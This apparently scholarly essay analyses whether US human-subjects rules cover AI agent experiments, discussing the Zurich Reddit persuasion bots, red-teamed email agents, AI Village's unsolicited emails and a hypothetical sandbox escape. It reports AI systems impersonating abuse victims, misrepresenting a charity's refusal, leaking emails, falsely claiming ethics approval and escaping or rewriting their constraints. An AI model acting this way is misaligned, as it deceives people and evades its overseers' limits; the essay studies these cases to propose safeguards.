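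None of these texts settles whether a program's conversation counts as the investigator's, and neither does newer material on AI. NIH's *Research Involving Super Intelligence*, whose title follows an executive order that changed the government's term for AI, tells researchers that they need review if a project meets the Common Rule's definition or the Food and Drug Administration's, but it does not address this question. The program HHS posted for OHRP's 2024 workshop on AI lists a talk on key regulatory terms and AI tools by a research integrity official from Virginia Tech, but a workshop talk is not guidance.

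If an office and a funder disagree, section 46.101(c) gives the head of the funding agency the final judgment on whether the rule covers an activity. That judgment must be consistent with the Belmont Report, which favors the instrument reading. Deception by a program takes away a person's chance to decide about taking part, just as deception by a graduate student does.

### AI accounts on r/changemyview

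On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A reply that changes someone's view earns a mark called a delta. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly joined these arguments using accounts that posted AI-written comments.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed an archive that the forum's moderators later released. The archive holds 1,532 comments from 33 accounts in 1,515 discussions. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments, so the archive may be incomplete.

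For each post, the system generated 16 possible replies. A language model compared them in a kind of tournament, and the winning reply went up after a random delay. The experiment had three conditions:

- In the generic condition, the system did not tailor the reply to the person.
- In the personalized condition, another model first read the person's posting history and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
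- In the third condition, the replies came from a model that the researchers had trained further on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

The third condition resembles what a self-modifying agent would do if it were scored on deltas, except that the researchers did the retraining and used old comments.

The personalized replies succeeded most often, at 18%, according to The Decoder. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) reports that the AI was three to six times more successful than humans. The researchers never formally published these results.

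Besides hiding that they were automated, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed some identity in the first person. The researchers said they had manually reviewed every comment for harm, so they either missed these claims or considered them acceptable.

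The researchers also falsely told the profiling model that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data," and they told it not to worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the prompt.

### The ethics committee's advice and the aftermath

Ho (2025) reports that a faculty ethics committee at Zurich had reviewed a project on whether AI could reduce polarization in political debate, and that the Reddit experiment was one of the project's four studies. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the project was submitted in April 2024 and that only the Reddit experiment used AI bots.

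The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging". According to 404 Media, it advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The researchers told nobody on the forum until they had finished, and they knowingly broke its rule against AI-generated comments. An American review board could have made these recommendations conditions of approval, which a federally funded team would have had to meet before starting.

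The researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, 2025. The moderators complained to the university, which replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. It also said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate to the value of the findings. The moderators told the forum on April 26. Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands". The researchers then apologized and decided not to publish. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments.

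The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that none of its researchers or students were engaged in the project while it ran. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but did not yet know whether to investigate the university or the individuals.

The timing of such a departure would also matter in the United States. Under the engagement guidance, a university whose staff no longer obtain the data would generally not be engaged in the research unless it still held the HHS award. A researcher who left and funded the work privately could take it out of the Common Rule altogether, even if the former employer's review board had seen the plan.

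### How the Common Rule would classify the Reddit experiment

If an American university had run the experiment with a federal grant, the people whose posts the accounts answered would have been human subjects. The researchers used the accounts to communicate with them, altered their discussions and recorded whether they changed their minds. The study measured the persuasiveness of language models by changes in people's opinions, so it collected data about people even if an office described it as a study of the models. There is little room to dispute who counts as the investigator, since the researchers say they checked the comments themselves.

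The profiling might be a second reason to count these people as subjects. Their posts were public, but the model may have generated private information by guessing traits they never disclosed. Whether that information was identifiable is less clear, because people on Reddit usually write under pseudonyms. An office would not need to settle that question, because the contact was enough to make them subjects.

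The definition would not cover other readers unless the researchers also collected information about them. A survivor of sexual assault who came across the invented victim's story, for example, might have been more upset by it than the person it was meant to persuade.

The study would not have been exempt. The exemption for surveys, interviews and the observation of public behavior does not fit researchers who join a discussion to change it. The exemption for benign behavioral interventions does not apply either, because the users had not agreed to take part or to be misled. Ohio University's *Exempt Categories revised Common Rule 2019* reproduces the regulation's examples of such interventions: playing an online game, solving puzzles under various noise conditions and dividing a small sum of cash. The profiling prompt had no age option below 18, so it could not flag minors.

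Jaidka and Ahmed describe their own study as exempt from IRB review because it covers public posts by non-humans and includes no identifiable information about people. Strictly, that is a reason to say that the study has no human subjects, not that it is exempt. A team that posts such comments to find out whether they persuade people needs a board's approval, but another team could later count the rhetorical devices in the same comments without approval because it would not contact anyone.

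### Whether a board could have waived consent

The board would then have had to decide whether the study qualified for a waiver of consent under section 46.116(f). The hardest condition to meet would have been minimal risk, which the rule defines by comparison with the harm and discomfort of daily life. In the university's favor, people on Reddit argue every day with strangers, some of whom lie. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, told Horizons that the AI's pose as a trauma therapist would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category, because people do not share traumatic events in everyday life. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, also rejected the label "low risk", according to Retraction Watch. Their view is more convincing for the comments about abuse, though most of the 1,532 comments were probably no more upsetting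 than an ordinary online argument.

The researchers would also have had to show that they could not practicably do the study without the waiver. They said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. That is plausible if every comment had to be labeled, but the forum could have posted a general notice instead. The AI Scientist team did something similar when it warned its reviewers that some papers were machine-written without saying which. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. Neither alternative shows exactly how unsuspecting people respond in a live argument. A board could therefore reasonably have accepted the researchers' claim, but it would still have had to ask why the study required false biographies.

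A waiver also must not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, and where appropriate the researchers must give subjects relevant information afterward. Hurst would have required a debriefing that let people withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, much as a researcher asks a school before studying its pupils. The Common Rule has no general requirement for such permission, so an American board would have had to justify it as a way to protect the subjects. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first.

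A board could probably have waived consent for a milder experiment with honest arguments, no profiling, the moderators' agreement and a prompt debriefing. It should have refused a waiver for the actual experiment. But Hurst conceded that she might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a therapist or an abuse victim. A board that reviews an agent's instructions before a study has the same difficulty, because it cannot read messages the agent has not yet written.

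### A citation from a student who was not told

Contact can be much weaker than this. In *Project Rachel* (2025), researchers published papers under the name of an invented AI scientist, Rachel So, to see whether the scholarly world would accept one. The papers disclosed that the author was an AI, but her Google Scholar profile did not make this obvious. A student cited one of the papers in a bachelor's thesis. The researchers wondered whether the student knew that So was an AI. They decided not to say anything yet, to avoid disturbing the experiment.

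If a student cites a paper that researchers published for anyone to read, a review office would probably not call the student a subject, because the researchers could find the citation without contacting the student. The answer would change if they sent the paper to selected students and recorded who cited it, because they would then be testing how those students responded.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

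*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) also describes AI agents that dealt with people, but the researchers were studying the agents. The team, led from Northeastern University, gave six agents their own virtual machines and access to email and the chat service Discord. The agents could edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions, though no test determined which edits were kept. The team first gave the agents the names of other people in the laboratory and told them to email each person a greeting.

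For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail. One persuaded an agent called Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so it wiped its local email setup, but the message remained on the provider's server. Another researcher, who had no authority over Ash, pretended that a request was urgent and obtained a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. The team counted at least ten significant security breaches.

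The twenty researchers communicated with the agents, and the team analyzed the conversations. The researchers were probably not human subjects, because they were doing the testing. Kaushik and colleagues' argument about crowdworkers applies even better to them, since they were AI researchers looking for faults in the agents and several co-wrote the paper. They probably weren't subjects under Northeastern's manual either, because its test is whom the research is about, and the results describe what the agents did.

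It is less clear whether outsiders were human subjects. Some people who gave the agents instructions had no affiliation with the laboratory, and the agents' owners had not introduced them. The mailboxes could also contain private messages from people who never agreed to take part. For one test of whether an agent would leak personal details, the team invented an owner with a false bank account number, which avoids exposing a real person. But if an agent disclosed a real outsider's private email and the researchers analyzed it, that person might be a subject.

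In the paper's ethics statement, Shapira and colleagues argue that the most urgent harms of AI come from its deliberate use by powerful states and companies, and that ethics should pay more attention to the concentration of power. They do not mention the twenty researchers, outsiders, consent or ethics review there, though elsewhere they say that participation was voluntary. They may have had a good reason not to seek board review, but they do not give one in the statement. They also released the full Discord conversations, so Kaushik and colleagues' proposal to add "releases" to the definition would matter if any of the logs contained information about participants.

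### Tests on the users of commercial platforms

Companies can test an agent's work on far more people than a university can. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes a system at Meta whose agents improve the software that ranks suggestions in a large search service. These suggestions appear when someone taps the search bar, before they type anything. Over 31 days, the agents tried 1,097 changes to the ranking model and kept 325, judging each one on stored data about earlier users.

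Meta then tested the final model on real users for more than a week. One group got suggestions from the old model and another from the new one, while the company measured what people did. The new model increased searches by 0.23%, with a margin of error of 0.15 percentage points, and made the suggestions appear more slowly. People ran this test after engineers had reviewed the final model. Li and colleagues state that the agent does not run online experiments itself.

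According to a checklist at the end of the paper, the work "was not classified as human-subjects research" and so did not need IRB approval. The checklist does not include who made that classification or on what grounds. The classification is doubtful under the federal definitions, because the company changed what people saw and used their behavior to reach a conclusion. The test was also part of the research design, since the paper's hypothesis required a statistically significant improvement among real users, and the paper includes general lessons for other engineers. These facts weaken a possible reply from the company that this was an ordinary product test and not research. Although the results describe a group, the company could calculate them only from what individual users did.

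If the test had been federally funded, it would probably have needed review by an ethics board unless the users had agreed in advance to take part. A waiver of consent would be much easier to justify than for the Reddit experiment, because slightly different search suggestions carry little risk and asking every user for consent could be impracticable.

Private funding keeps the test outside the Common Rule. Meta's employees did the work on Meta's own systems, and the paper gives no sign of federal support. The rule would not apply even if the company agreed that its users were human subjects. It also would not apply to a riskier privately funded test, such as the one in which Facebook altered thousands of people's news feeds to see how their friends' positive or negative posts affected their moods. That test drew criticism in 2014, and the company later admitted that it had gone about the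 test the wrong way, according to Swissinfo.

Li and colleagues also describe a system at YouTube that combines fast experiments on stored data with a slower loop that launches changes on the live service and monitors them. In such a design, users' responses can help decide what the system tries next, and the users may never learn that their responses were used to evaluate the changes.

A company's test does not automatically come under review when a university joins it. Under the engagement guidance, an institution is not engaged if its staff only help write a paper about a study. The university would be engaged if the test were part of its own HHS-funded, non-exempt research with human subjects. It would also be engaged if its staff took part in such research by changing what users saw or by obtaining identifiable private records of what users did. It is less clear whether the university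 would be engaged if a professor supplied the agent and received only the final percentages.

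## Who decides, and what happens when a run changes course

A review office can apply the definitions only to projects it sees. The Common Rule does not specify who decides whether a project meets them, and it relies on researchers to submit their projects.

### Who makes the determination

A not-human-subjects determination is a finding, usually by an IRB office, that a project falls outside the rule. Institutions choose who makes it. At Marshall University, each IRB chair and the director of the research integrity office can decide whether a study is human subjects research. Researchers who are unsure send the office an abstract. NIH encourages unsure researchers to ask its human subjects office or its IRB.

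Researchers may also want to decide for themselves whether a study is exempt. According to HHS's answers about exempt research, the regulations do not require anyone else to take part in that decision, although it has to be correct. But OHRP has long recommended that institutions not let investigators decide alone, because investigators have a conflict of interest. For example, an investigator who wants to start work soon has a reason to conclude that no review is needed.

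OHRP accepts a compromise in which the investigator fills in a checklist of simple yes-or-no questions, files it with the office and starts at once. This is more permissive than Kaushik and colleagues' reading, under which an IRB must certify an exemption. The HHS answers still use the exemptions' section number from before the 2018 Requirements, and they do not discuss findings that a project has no human subjects. The conflict of interest is at least as strong for those findings, because they free the researcher from the whole rule.

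A checklist would work for self-modifying agents only if it included the right questions. Many computer scientists would answer "no" without hesitation if asked whether their project involves human subjects. They could more easily give a correct answer if asked whether the agent can send a message to anyone outside the laboratory.

### What a submission should contain

HHS recommends that whoever makes an exemption decision have enough information to make it correctly, and that the record include the exemption category. The Common Rule doesn't prescribe a form for requesting a determination that a project has no human subjects, so the office may receive only an abstract. The description "A coding agent improves itself on programming tasks in a sandbox" would lead the office to the right answer for the base experiment, but it could also describe an agent with a working email account. The Minnesota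 researchers' late determination was unreliable because they had told their board too little about the experiment.

NIH wants investigators to explain in the study plan how they will use AI. For a self-modifying agent, a useful explanation would cover which outside systems the agent can reach, which accounts it uses to reach them, where its tasks come from, and who or what produces its scores. It should also identify which of these the agent can change by rewriting its own code.

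### If the answer is wrong

If an office wrongly finds that a federally funded project has no human subjects, the laboratory may start research that needed approval. Section 46.103(d), as published in the Federal Register, forbids covered research from starting before the institution has certified a board's approval, so a later approval cannot make the early start compliant. Under section 46.123, the funding agency can suspend or end its support if the institution has materially failed to comply. The rule has no exception for honest mistakes, but because OHRP opens few investigations, many errors probably go unnoticed.

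The larger gap is that researchers who see no people in a project have no reason to ask the office whether it needs review. OHRP's training lesson *What Is Human Subjects Research?* teaches the test, but a computer scientist has to suspect that the subject is relevant before opening it. This does no harm in the base experiment, because the office would have agreed that there were no human subjects. It becomes a problem when a project involves people but looks just as technical to those running it, as the Minnesota study did.

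### How authors answer the NeurIPS question

Published papers give some evidence of what researchers do in practice. Authors who submit to NeurIPS complete a 16-question checklist. One question asks whether the paper describes the risks to study participants, and whether the authors disclosed those risks and obtained approval from an IRB or equivalent body. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" with a short justification. "N/A" means that the paper involves neither crowdsourcing nor research with human subjects. The guidelines do not define a human subject, and authors do not have to say who decided that the study had none.

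According to McKee, about 6% of papers at recent NeurIPS conferences indicated that the authors had collected original data from people. "N/A" should therefore be the usual answer, and usually the correct one. The following papers from 2026 are examples, not a survey, so they cannot show how common each kind of answer is.

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, built 90 practice problems in which an agent has to diagnose and repair a fault in a cloud computing system. They answered "N/A", although an expert re-scored 100 of the agents' diagnoses to check the language model that normally does the scoring. The expert and the model agreed on 95% of them. Clark and colleagues explain that the expert was a co-author, not a recruited participant. That is a good reason, and it fits Kaushik and colleagues' argument for treating such raters as members of the research team. *SREGym* also shows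 why an office should not rely on labels. The paper calls its environment "live", but software simulates the users, so an outage there affects no real people.

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested ten language models on searching, coding, reasoning and using tools. They also answered "N/A", explaining that nobody outside the research team took part. The answer is very likely right, but the explanation leaves out people the agents could have contacted. The agents could call any of 301 tools on any task. In one example, an agent queried a public library of AI models, which involves no contact with a person. A review office would want to know whether any of the other tools could send a message.

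The answer in *From Benchmark to Bench* (Llompart, Guner and colleagues, 2026) is harder to defend. The team built MAGI, an agent that proposes drug molecules and revises its own objectives as results come in. In a blinded evaluation with 28 questions, four practicing chemists could not tell the agent's molecules from real compounds. The team stated in the checklist that this evaluation "involves human subjects", but answered "no" to the IRB question, explaining that the experts only rated molecules and that the study "carries no risk".

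The researchers judged the risk to be low, which is plausible. They work in Sweden, Finland and the United Kingdom, and their institutions may not have required a review. But under the Common Rule, low risk could at most help the study qualify for an exemption, and OHRP would not want the investigators to decide alone whether it did. An independent reviewer might also have asked whether the chemists were free to refuse, since they did the ratings as part of their normal work.

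Meta's engineers tested new search suggestions on the company's users and reported a classification without saying who made it. The NeurIPS checklist does not require that information. Authors also complete the checklist after the experiment and must at first omit anything that identifies their institution, so the conference's reviewers cannot easily check a determination. The checklist's question may make authors think about ethics review before their next project, but it comes too late for the one they are submitting.

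### Three provisions for changed plans

A determination that was correct when the office made it can be wrong a month later. Three sections of the Common Rule deal with plans that are incomplete or change.

Section 46.118 covers grants that an agency awards before the researchers have definite plans for human subjects. Its examples include projects where involving people depends on finishing an instrument or on earlier animal studies. The section would fit a laboratory that hopes to try its best agent on volunteer programmers in the third year, if the agent is good enough. The laboratory can accept the grant and run the sandbox experiment, but unless the later study is exempt, it cannot involve any programmers until a board has approved the project and the university has certified the approval to the agency.

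Section 46.119, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Research undertaken without the intention of involving human subjects*, covers research that began without the intention of involving people. If someone later proposes to involve human subjects, a board must first review and approve the research, the institution must certify this to the funding agency, and the agency must give final approval to the change. Section 46.118 doesn't require that final approval; section 46.119 presumably adds it because the agency agreed to fund a project without human subjects. Exempt research is again excluded, so a laboratory that adds a short anonymous survey of programmers could probably skip these steps.

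Section 46.108 applies to studies that a board already oversees. The institution must have written procedures to ensure that investigators promptly report proposed changes and wait for the board's approval before making them. Investigators may act without approval to remove an apparent immediate hazard to a subject. In an archived answer from 2012, HHS tells them to report these changes promptly. The institution must also have procedures for reporting "unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects or others" to the board, university officials, the funding agency and OHRP.

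The words "or others" in section 46.108 can cover people who are not subjects. If a federally funded study with human subjects also put agents on a university network and one of the agents caused an outage, the university might have to report that the outage harmed the network's users. The same outage in a project without human subjects would not trigger a report under that section, because no board oversees the project.

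For exempt studies, HHS's *Investigator Responsibilities* advises researchers to consult their institution if "planned changes" might end the exemption. Section 46.119 similarly depends on someone proposing to involve people, and section 46.108 covers proposed changes. This works when a person changes the plan, but an agent can find a stranger's address and write to it before anyone in the laboratory has proposed anything.

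### The AI Village's unsolicited emails

The nonprofit Sage has run the AI Village as a public experiment since April 2025. The agents have their own computers, internet access, email accounts and a group chat, and they usually get a new goal each week. Each agent keeps written notes that go into its later instructions but, unlike the agent in the base experiment, does not rewrite its own code.

In November 2025, AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* described how four agents had tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. The agents had been promoting a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and later a word puzzle. They had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Heifer International, the one charity that answered about the benefits tool, turned the agents down in two replies. The agents then told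 other charities that Heifer had validated the tool.

In the week of Christmas 2025, the agents' goal was to do random acts of kindness. They sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to software developers and educators before the programmers Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum complained, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025).

Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, used the project's records to reconstruct how one of the emails came to be sent. On Christmas Day, an agent running on the model Claude Opus 4.5 chose Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, as a recipient and found his address in the public record of a code change. It reported finding the address at 18:37 UTC and reported sending the email six minutes later. Pike responded with a furious public post.

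The organizers then instructed the agents not to send unsolicited emails. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, acknowledged that the organizers should probably have done this when the agents began writing to charities. Nobody had planned the email to Pike, but the organizers had given the agents email accounts so that they could act in the real world, had seen them write to strangers, and had then set a goal that was hard to pursue without contacting anyone. A review office could reasonably have foreseen such contact and asked about it before the week began.

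### Subjects or bystanders

Sage is a charity that asks for donations, and the accounts of the project mention no federal funding, so the Common Rule probably did not apply. If a university had run the same project with a federal grant, the work would probably have counted as research. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the aim as exploring what AI agents can do, what they tend to do and how they behave together. The organizers publish their analyses and have released more than a year of transcripts for other researchers to study.

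Most people who ignored an email lost a little time, but they were bystanders because the organizers learned nothing about them from the contact.

Pike's case is less clear, because the email angered him and the organizers mentioned his reaction when explaining why they changed the agents' instructions. But he posted his reaction publicly, and the organizers used it to manage the project, not to draw conclusions about how people respond to AI. He is better described as a bystander too. That would change if the organizers collected recipients' reactions to learn which kinds of thank-you note people resent.

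The two programmers whose complaints reached the agents have a stronger claim to be subjects than the Heifer employees do. The programmers expressed their own views, and AI Digest's summary of the week presents their complaints as the reason the agents changed course. An office that judges a study by its topic would still say the project was about the agents. The Heifer employees' replies were about what the charity could accept and how it selects projects, much as the farm workers in Pratt's example described their farm's policies.

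The email to Pike ended with a notice that all conversations with the system are public by default. The notice matters little here, because information obtained through contact need not be private to meet the Common Rule's definition. A reply would probably not be identifiable private information, since a recipient who read the notice could hardly expect the reply to stay private.

An earlier AI Village goal left much less doubt, because the organizers told the agents to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. In *Research Robots*, Tekofsky reports that the agents recruited 39 people for a survey about trust in AI recommendations but forgot to include the experimental condition. The respondents would have been human subjects under the Common Rule, though a review board might well have found the survey exempt.

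One agent also drafted a survey that falsely promised payment and an ethics review board, but never sent it. The organizers intervened because they worried that the agents would mislead participants with false promises of money, confidentiality and ethics approval. A university should therefore not accept an agent's statement that its study has ethics approval or does not need it.

### An agent that leaves its sandbox

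The AI Village agents had email accounts from the start. In the base experiment, the laboratory has told the review office that the agent cannot reach anyone, and the office agreed that the project has no human subjects. Suppose that in the 140th round the agent finds a gap in the sandbox and emails a stranger who maintains one of the programming tasks to ask why a test keeps failing. The maintainer explains the fault and apologizes for the slow reply, saying he has been ill. The researchers find the exchange in the log the next morning.

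The argument that no investigator interacted with the maintainer is strongest here, because the researchers had tried to prevent any contact. It is also hard to call the email a manipulation "performed for research purposes". Even if the office treats the agent as the researchers' instrument, the explanation of the fault is information about software. But the maintainer sent the remark about his illness to one correspondent and did not expect it to become public, so the laboratory has arguably obtained identifiable private information just by receiving it. As with the stray letter on the student server, an office would probably let the researchers delete the remark without insisting that he was a subject.

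It is unclear whether the university broke the Common Rule overnight. Nobody had proposed to involve human subjects, so section 46.119 does not quite apply. The university could reasonably say it relied on a sound determination. It would have a much weaker excuse if it restarted the run without fixing the problem and the agent wrote to someone else.

Section 46.119 does fit if the researchers next decide to study how the agent persuaded a stranger to help. They would then be proposing to use information about him and should go to the board before they analyze his reply. The board can decide whether they may use the reply and whether they should tell him that he was writing to a program, but it cannot approve the original email after the fact. If the researchers report only that the agent escaped and leave his reply out of their analysis, he probably remains a bystander, and the Common Rule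 does not require anyone to tell him.

### Conditions to write down in advance

AI Village later began requiring its agents to submit the recipient and the message through an approval tool before writing to a real person or posting on a site meant for people. Binksmith explains that the organizers approve a request only if the message should be of substantial value to the recipient, because agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. Agents do not need approval to answer people who wrote to them first, or to contact AI systems outside the project.

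At a university, a tool like this would show a person the proposal before the contact took place, which is the step that section 46.119 assumes. The AI Village version is weak because it appears to depend on the agents following instructions. Willison notes that an agent with unrestricted access to a computer could open a free email account elsewhere. A self-modifying agent might also delete the instruction while rewriting its own code, and the laboratory's software would keep the new version if it scored well. The limits therefore need to be in software that the agent cannot edit.

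A laboratory could include four conditions in its request for a determination:

- **Permitted contacts:** The laboratory lists every person and outside service the agent may contact. For the base experiment, the list might contain only the company that supplies the language model. The network blocks everything else.
- **Logging:** A computer outside the sandbox records each outgoing message and connection, with the time and the version of the agent. If a stranger replies, the researchers set the reply aside and do not analyze it until the review office has responded.
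- **Stop rule:** The software halts the run as soon as the agent contacts, or tries to contact, anyone who is not on the list, and a named person decides whether to restart it. Checking the log each morning would be too slow, since the agent that emailed Pike needed only minutes.
- **Trigger for consulting the IRB:** The laboratory tells the office within one working day if the agent has written to an outsider, received a reply or opened private records. It also asks before giving the agent a new account, recruiting outside raters or using people's reactions as a score.

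The office could then limit its determination to the project as described, so that the determination lapses if the laboratory changes the conditions or the agent breaches them. The Common Rule does not require such conditions for a project without human subjects, so the university would have to adopt and enforce them under its own policy.

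## What a board may weigh once it has jurisdiction

Suppose the laboratory puts its agent back on the student server and recruits ten experienced programmers to rate the agent's repairs. The programmers also agree to wear wrist sensors that record their heart rates, so the laboratory can study how stressful it is to check an AI system's work. The programmers are clearly human subjects, and the exemptions for surveys and benign behavioral interventions do not apply because neither covers physiological measurements. If a federal grant funds the study, the laboratory needs a board's approval before it starts.

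The criteria the board has to apply are about the ten programmers, but other people have more to lose if the agent goes wrong.

### The approval criteria

Section 46.111(a), in HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), lists what a board must find before it approves a study:

- The researchers minimize risks to subjects by using a sound design and avoiding unnecessary exposure.
- The risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and to the importance of the knowledge the study should produce.
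- The selection of subjects is equitable.
- The researchers will obtain and document consent, unless the board waives these steps.
- Where appropriate, the researchers monitor the data for the subjects' safety and protect their privacy.

If some subjects are vulnerable to pressure, the study also needs extra safeguards for them.

The second criterion, section 46.111(a)(2), requires the board to weigh risks against benefits, which is what most people think of as ethics review. The *Institutional Review Board Guidebook*, an older federal handbook, breaks this into steps. The board identifies the risks, makes sure the researchers reduce them as far as possible, identifies the probable benefits, and judges whether the benefits justify the remaining risks. The handbook defines risk as the probability of harm from "participation in a research study", which leaves out anyone who does not participate.

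Under Section 46.111(a)(2), boards should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks they are responsible for. The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example.

For the study with ten raters, the criteria would work out roughly as follows:

| Risk | Who bears it | How the board treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating sessions are long and stressful | The raters | Weighs it and can require shorter sessions |
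| Someone outside the team learns a rater's heart rate or scores | The raters | Checks the privacy protections |
| The professor's own students feel they have to sign up | The raters | Checks recruitment and consent |
| The agent copies a student's private file into its log | The student | Applies the same criteria if the student counts as a subject |
| The agent crashes the server | Everyone who uses it | No criterion covers it, though the board may raise it |
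| The agent damages a computer outside the university | The owner and users | No criterion covers it, though the board may raise it |
| Criminals use the published agent to break into systems | The public | Should not consider it |
| Better agents put programmers out of work | Programmers, perhaps including the raters | Should not consider it |

The last row applies even to the raters. The *Guidebook* describes long-range effects as a potential risk to subjects but explains that boards should not count them.

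The raters face no more than minimal risk, so the study would probably qualify for expedited review. A cautious board might disagree, because the definition of minimal risk refers to harm "anticipated in the proposed research" without specifying whose harm. If that includes harm to anyone, a serious chance of a damaging crash would require review by the full board. But the definition compares the risk with those of daily life and routine examinations, which suggests that its drafters meant harm to subjects.

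### Harm during the run and harm from the results

An agent can do harm during an experiment, and someone can later do harm with the results, such as a published method or the agent itself. The long-range clause concerns only the later harm, and only when it is a long-range effect of applying knowledge gained in the research. If the agent crashes a server in the second week of the experiment, the harm is neither long-range nor the result of applying such knowledge.

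OHRP's workshop report *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021) includes a talk by Seema Shah, a professor of medical ethics at Northwestern University, who noted that people disagree about what the clause excludes. Some think it excludes all risks to third parties, meaning people outside the study, while others think it only separates a board's work from policy analysis. The wording favors the second reading. Even on that reading, a board may consider the crash but doesn't have to, because the criterion otherwise mentions only risks to subjects.

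Some cases are harder to sort. Suppose the agent copies itself to a computer outside the university during the run, and the copy does damage six months later. The clause should not prevent a board from asking about that damage, because nobody applied any knowledge to cause it, even though the delay is long. Suppose instead that the laboratory publishes the improved agent and a criminal uses it the following week. The clause probably covers this case, although a week isn't long-range in the ordinary sense and an agent is a tool as much as it is knowledge. The agent embodies knowledge gained in the experiment, and the harm depends on a stranger's decision to misuse it. The clause should not cover publishing the agent's logs with a student's private letter still in them, because the release itself does the harm.

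The drafters had reasons for the clause that tells boards not to consider the long-range effects of applying research findings. The *Guidebook* gives the examples of memory research that might help advertisers encourage harmful buying habits, and findings on race or gender and intelligence that might affect public policy. A board that could block studies because of such effects would be deciding what society is allowed to find out. *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research*, a case study of research on people's exposure to environmental toxins, suggests that boards sometimes consider policy effects anyway and so may not be following the regulations. Researchers who study pollution have good reason to want the clause enforced.

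### Benefits to society count, harms to society do not

In October 2022, SACHRP complained that the rule lets a board count benefits to society, in the form of important knowledge, but not harms to society. The consent requirements are similarly uneven, because researchers must tell subjects about benefits to the subject "or to others" but about foreseeable risks only to the subject. The committee thought this favors AI research, whose most important harms fall on groups and not on individual participants.

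In the example, the board may count the value of agents that repair software as a reason to accept the raters' stress, but it must not count the chance that the same agents will find security holes for criminals as a reason against the study. Excluding benefits to society too would treat benefits and harms alike, but it would not change the outcome here, because the raters' stress is slight enough to accept for very little in return. The board could object to the agent itself only if it were allowed to consider harms to society.

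A board determined to weigh misuse might try to do so indirectly, by finding that knowledge so open to misuse is not very important. The clause limits only what counts as a risk, so its wording leaves some room for this argument, but the board would still be weighing something the drafters told it not to weigh.

### SACHRP's recommendations on non-subjects

SACHRP had addressed harm to people who are not research subjects seven months earlier. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) starts from the question of how far a board already reviewing a study with human subjects should consider risks to everyone else.

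The committee called these people non-subjects, a term that included those who are only likely to be exposed to a risk. It avoided "bystander", which suggests that the person is nearby, and "third party", which may suggest that the person matters less. The students on the server fit the definition well, since most of them would be far from the laboratory.

The definition also includes people whom researchers contact, or collect private information about, only to find out whether the study has put them at risk. If the laboratory called students after a crash to ask what they had lost, the students would not generally become subjects, because the laboratory would be calling to assess the damage. That could change if the laboratory used the calls to study systematically how outages affect people.

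SACHRP had little regulatory text to work with beyond special provisions on pregnancy and the requirement to report unanticipated problems involving risks to "subjects or others". The committee conceded that this wording does not require boards to reduce risks to others, but thought it showed that such risks are relevant to a board's work. The reporting requirement applies only after something has gone wrong. OHRP counts an incident as an unanticipated problem only if, among other conditions, it was unexpected given the procedures in the protocol. So a board that never asked about crashes when it reviewed a study might later receive a report of one.

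Section 46.113 would also limit how the board could respond. The board could not suspend the study over a crash that hurt only students unless the laboratory had also broken a condition of the board's approval. A board that wants to protect the server should therefore write limits on the agent into its initial approval.

The committee's ethical argument was stronger than its regulatory one. The committee pointed out that the US government had made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and 2 grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis from men in the Tuskegee study, though none of these relatives had been subjects. The Belmont Report also mentions risks to subjects' families and to society, but adds that risks to the subjects themselves will normally carry special weight.

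### Which outside risks would qualify

SACHRP recommended that boards review a risk to non-subjects only if it is greater than minimal. They should consider how probable and how serious the harm is, whether anyone could foresee it, and how directly the research causes it. One sentence in the document refers instead to "greater than minimal risk studies", which could exclude the rater study because the raters are safe. The formal recommendation is clearer and applies the threshold to the risk to non-subjects.

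This threshold would exclude many experiments. University servers go down from time to time, so an hour's outage on a quiet afternoon is an ordinary risk of student life and would fall below the threshold. An agent that might permanently delete coursework, or one with access to a hospital's appointment system, would exceed it.

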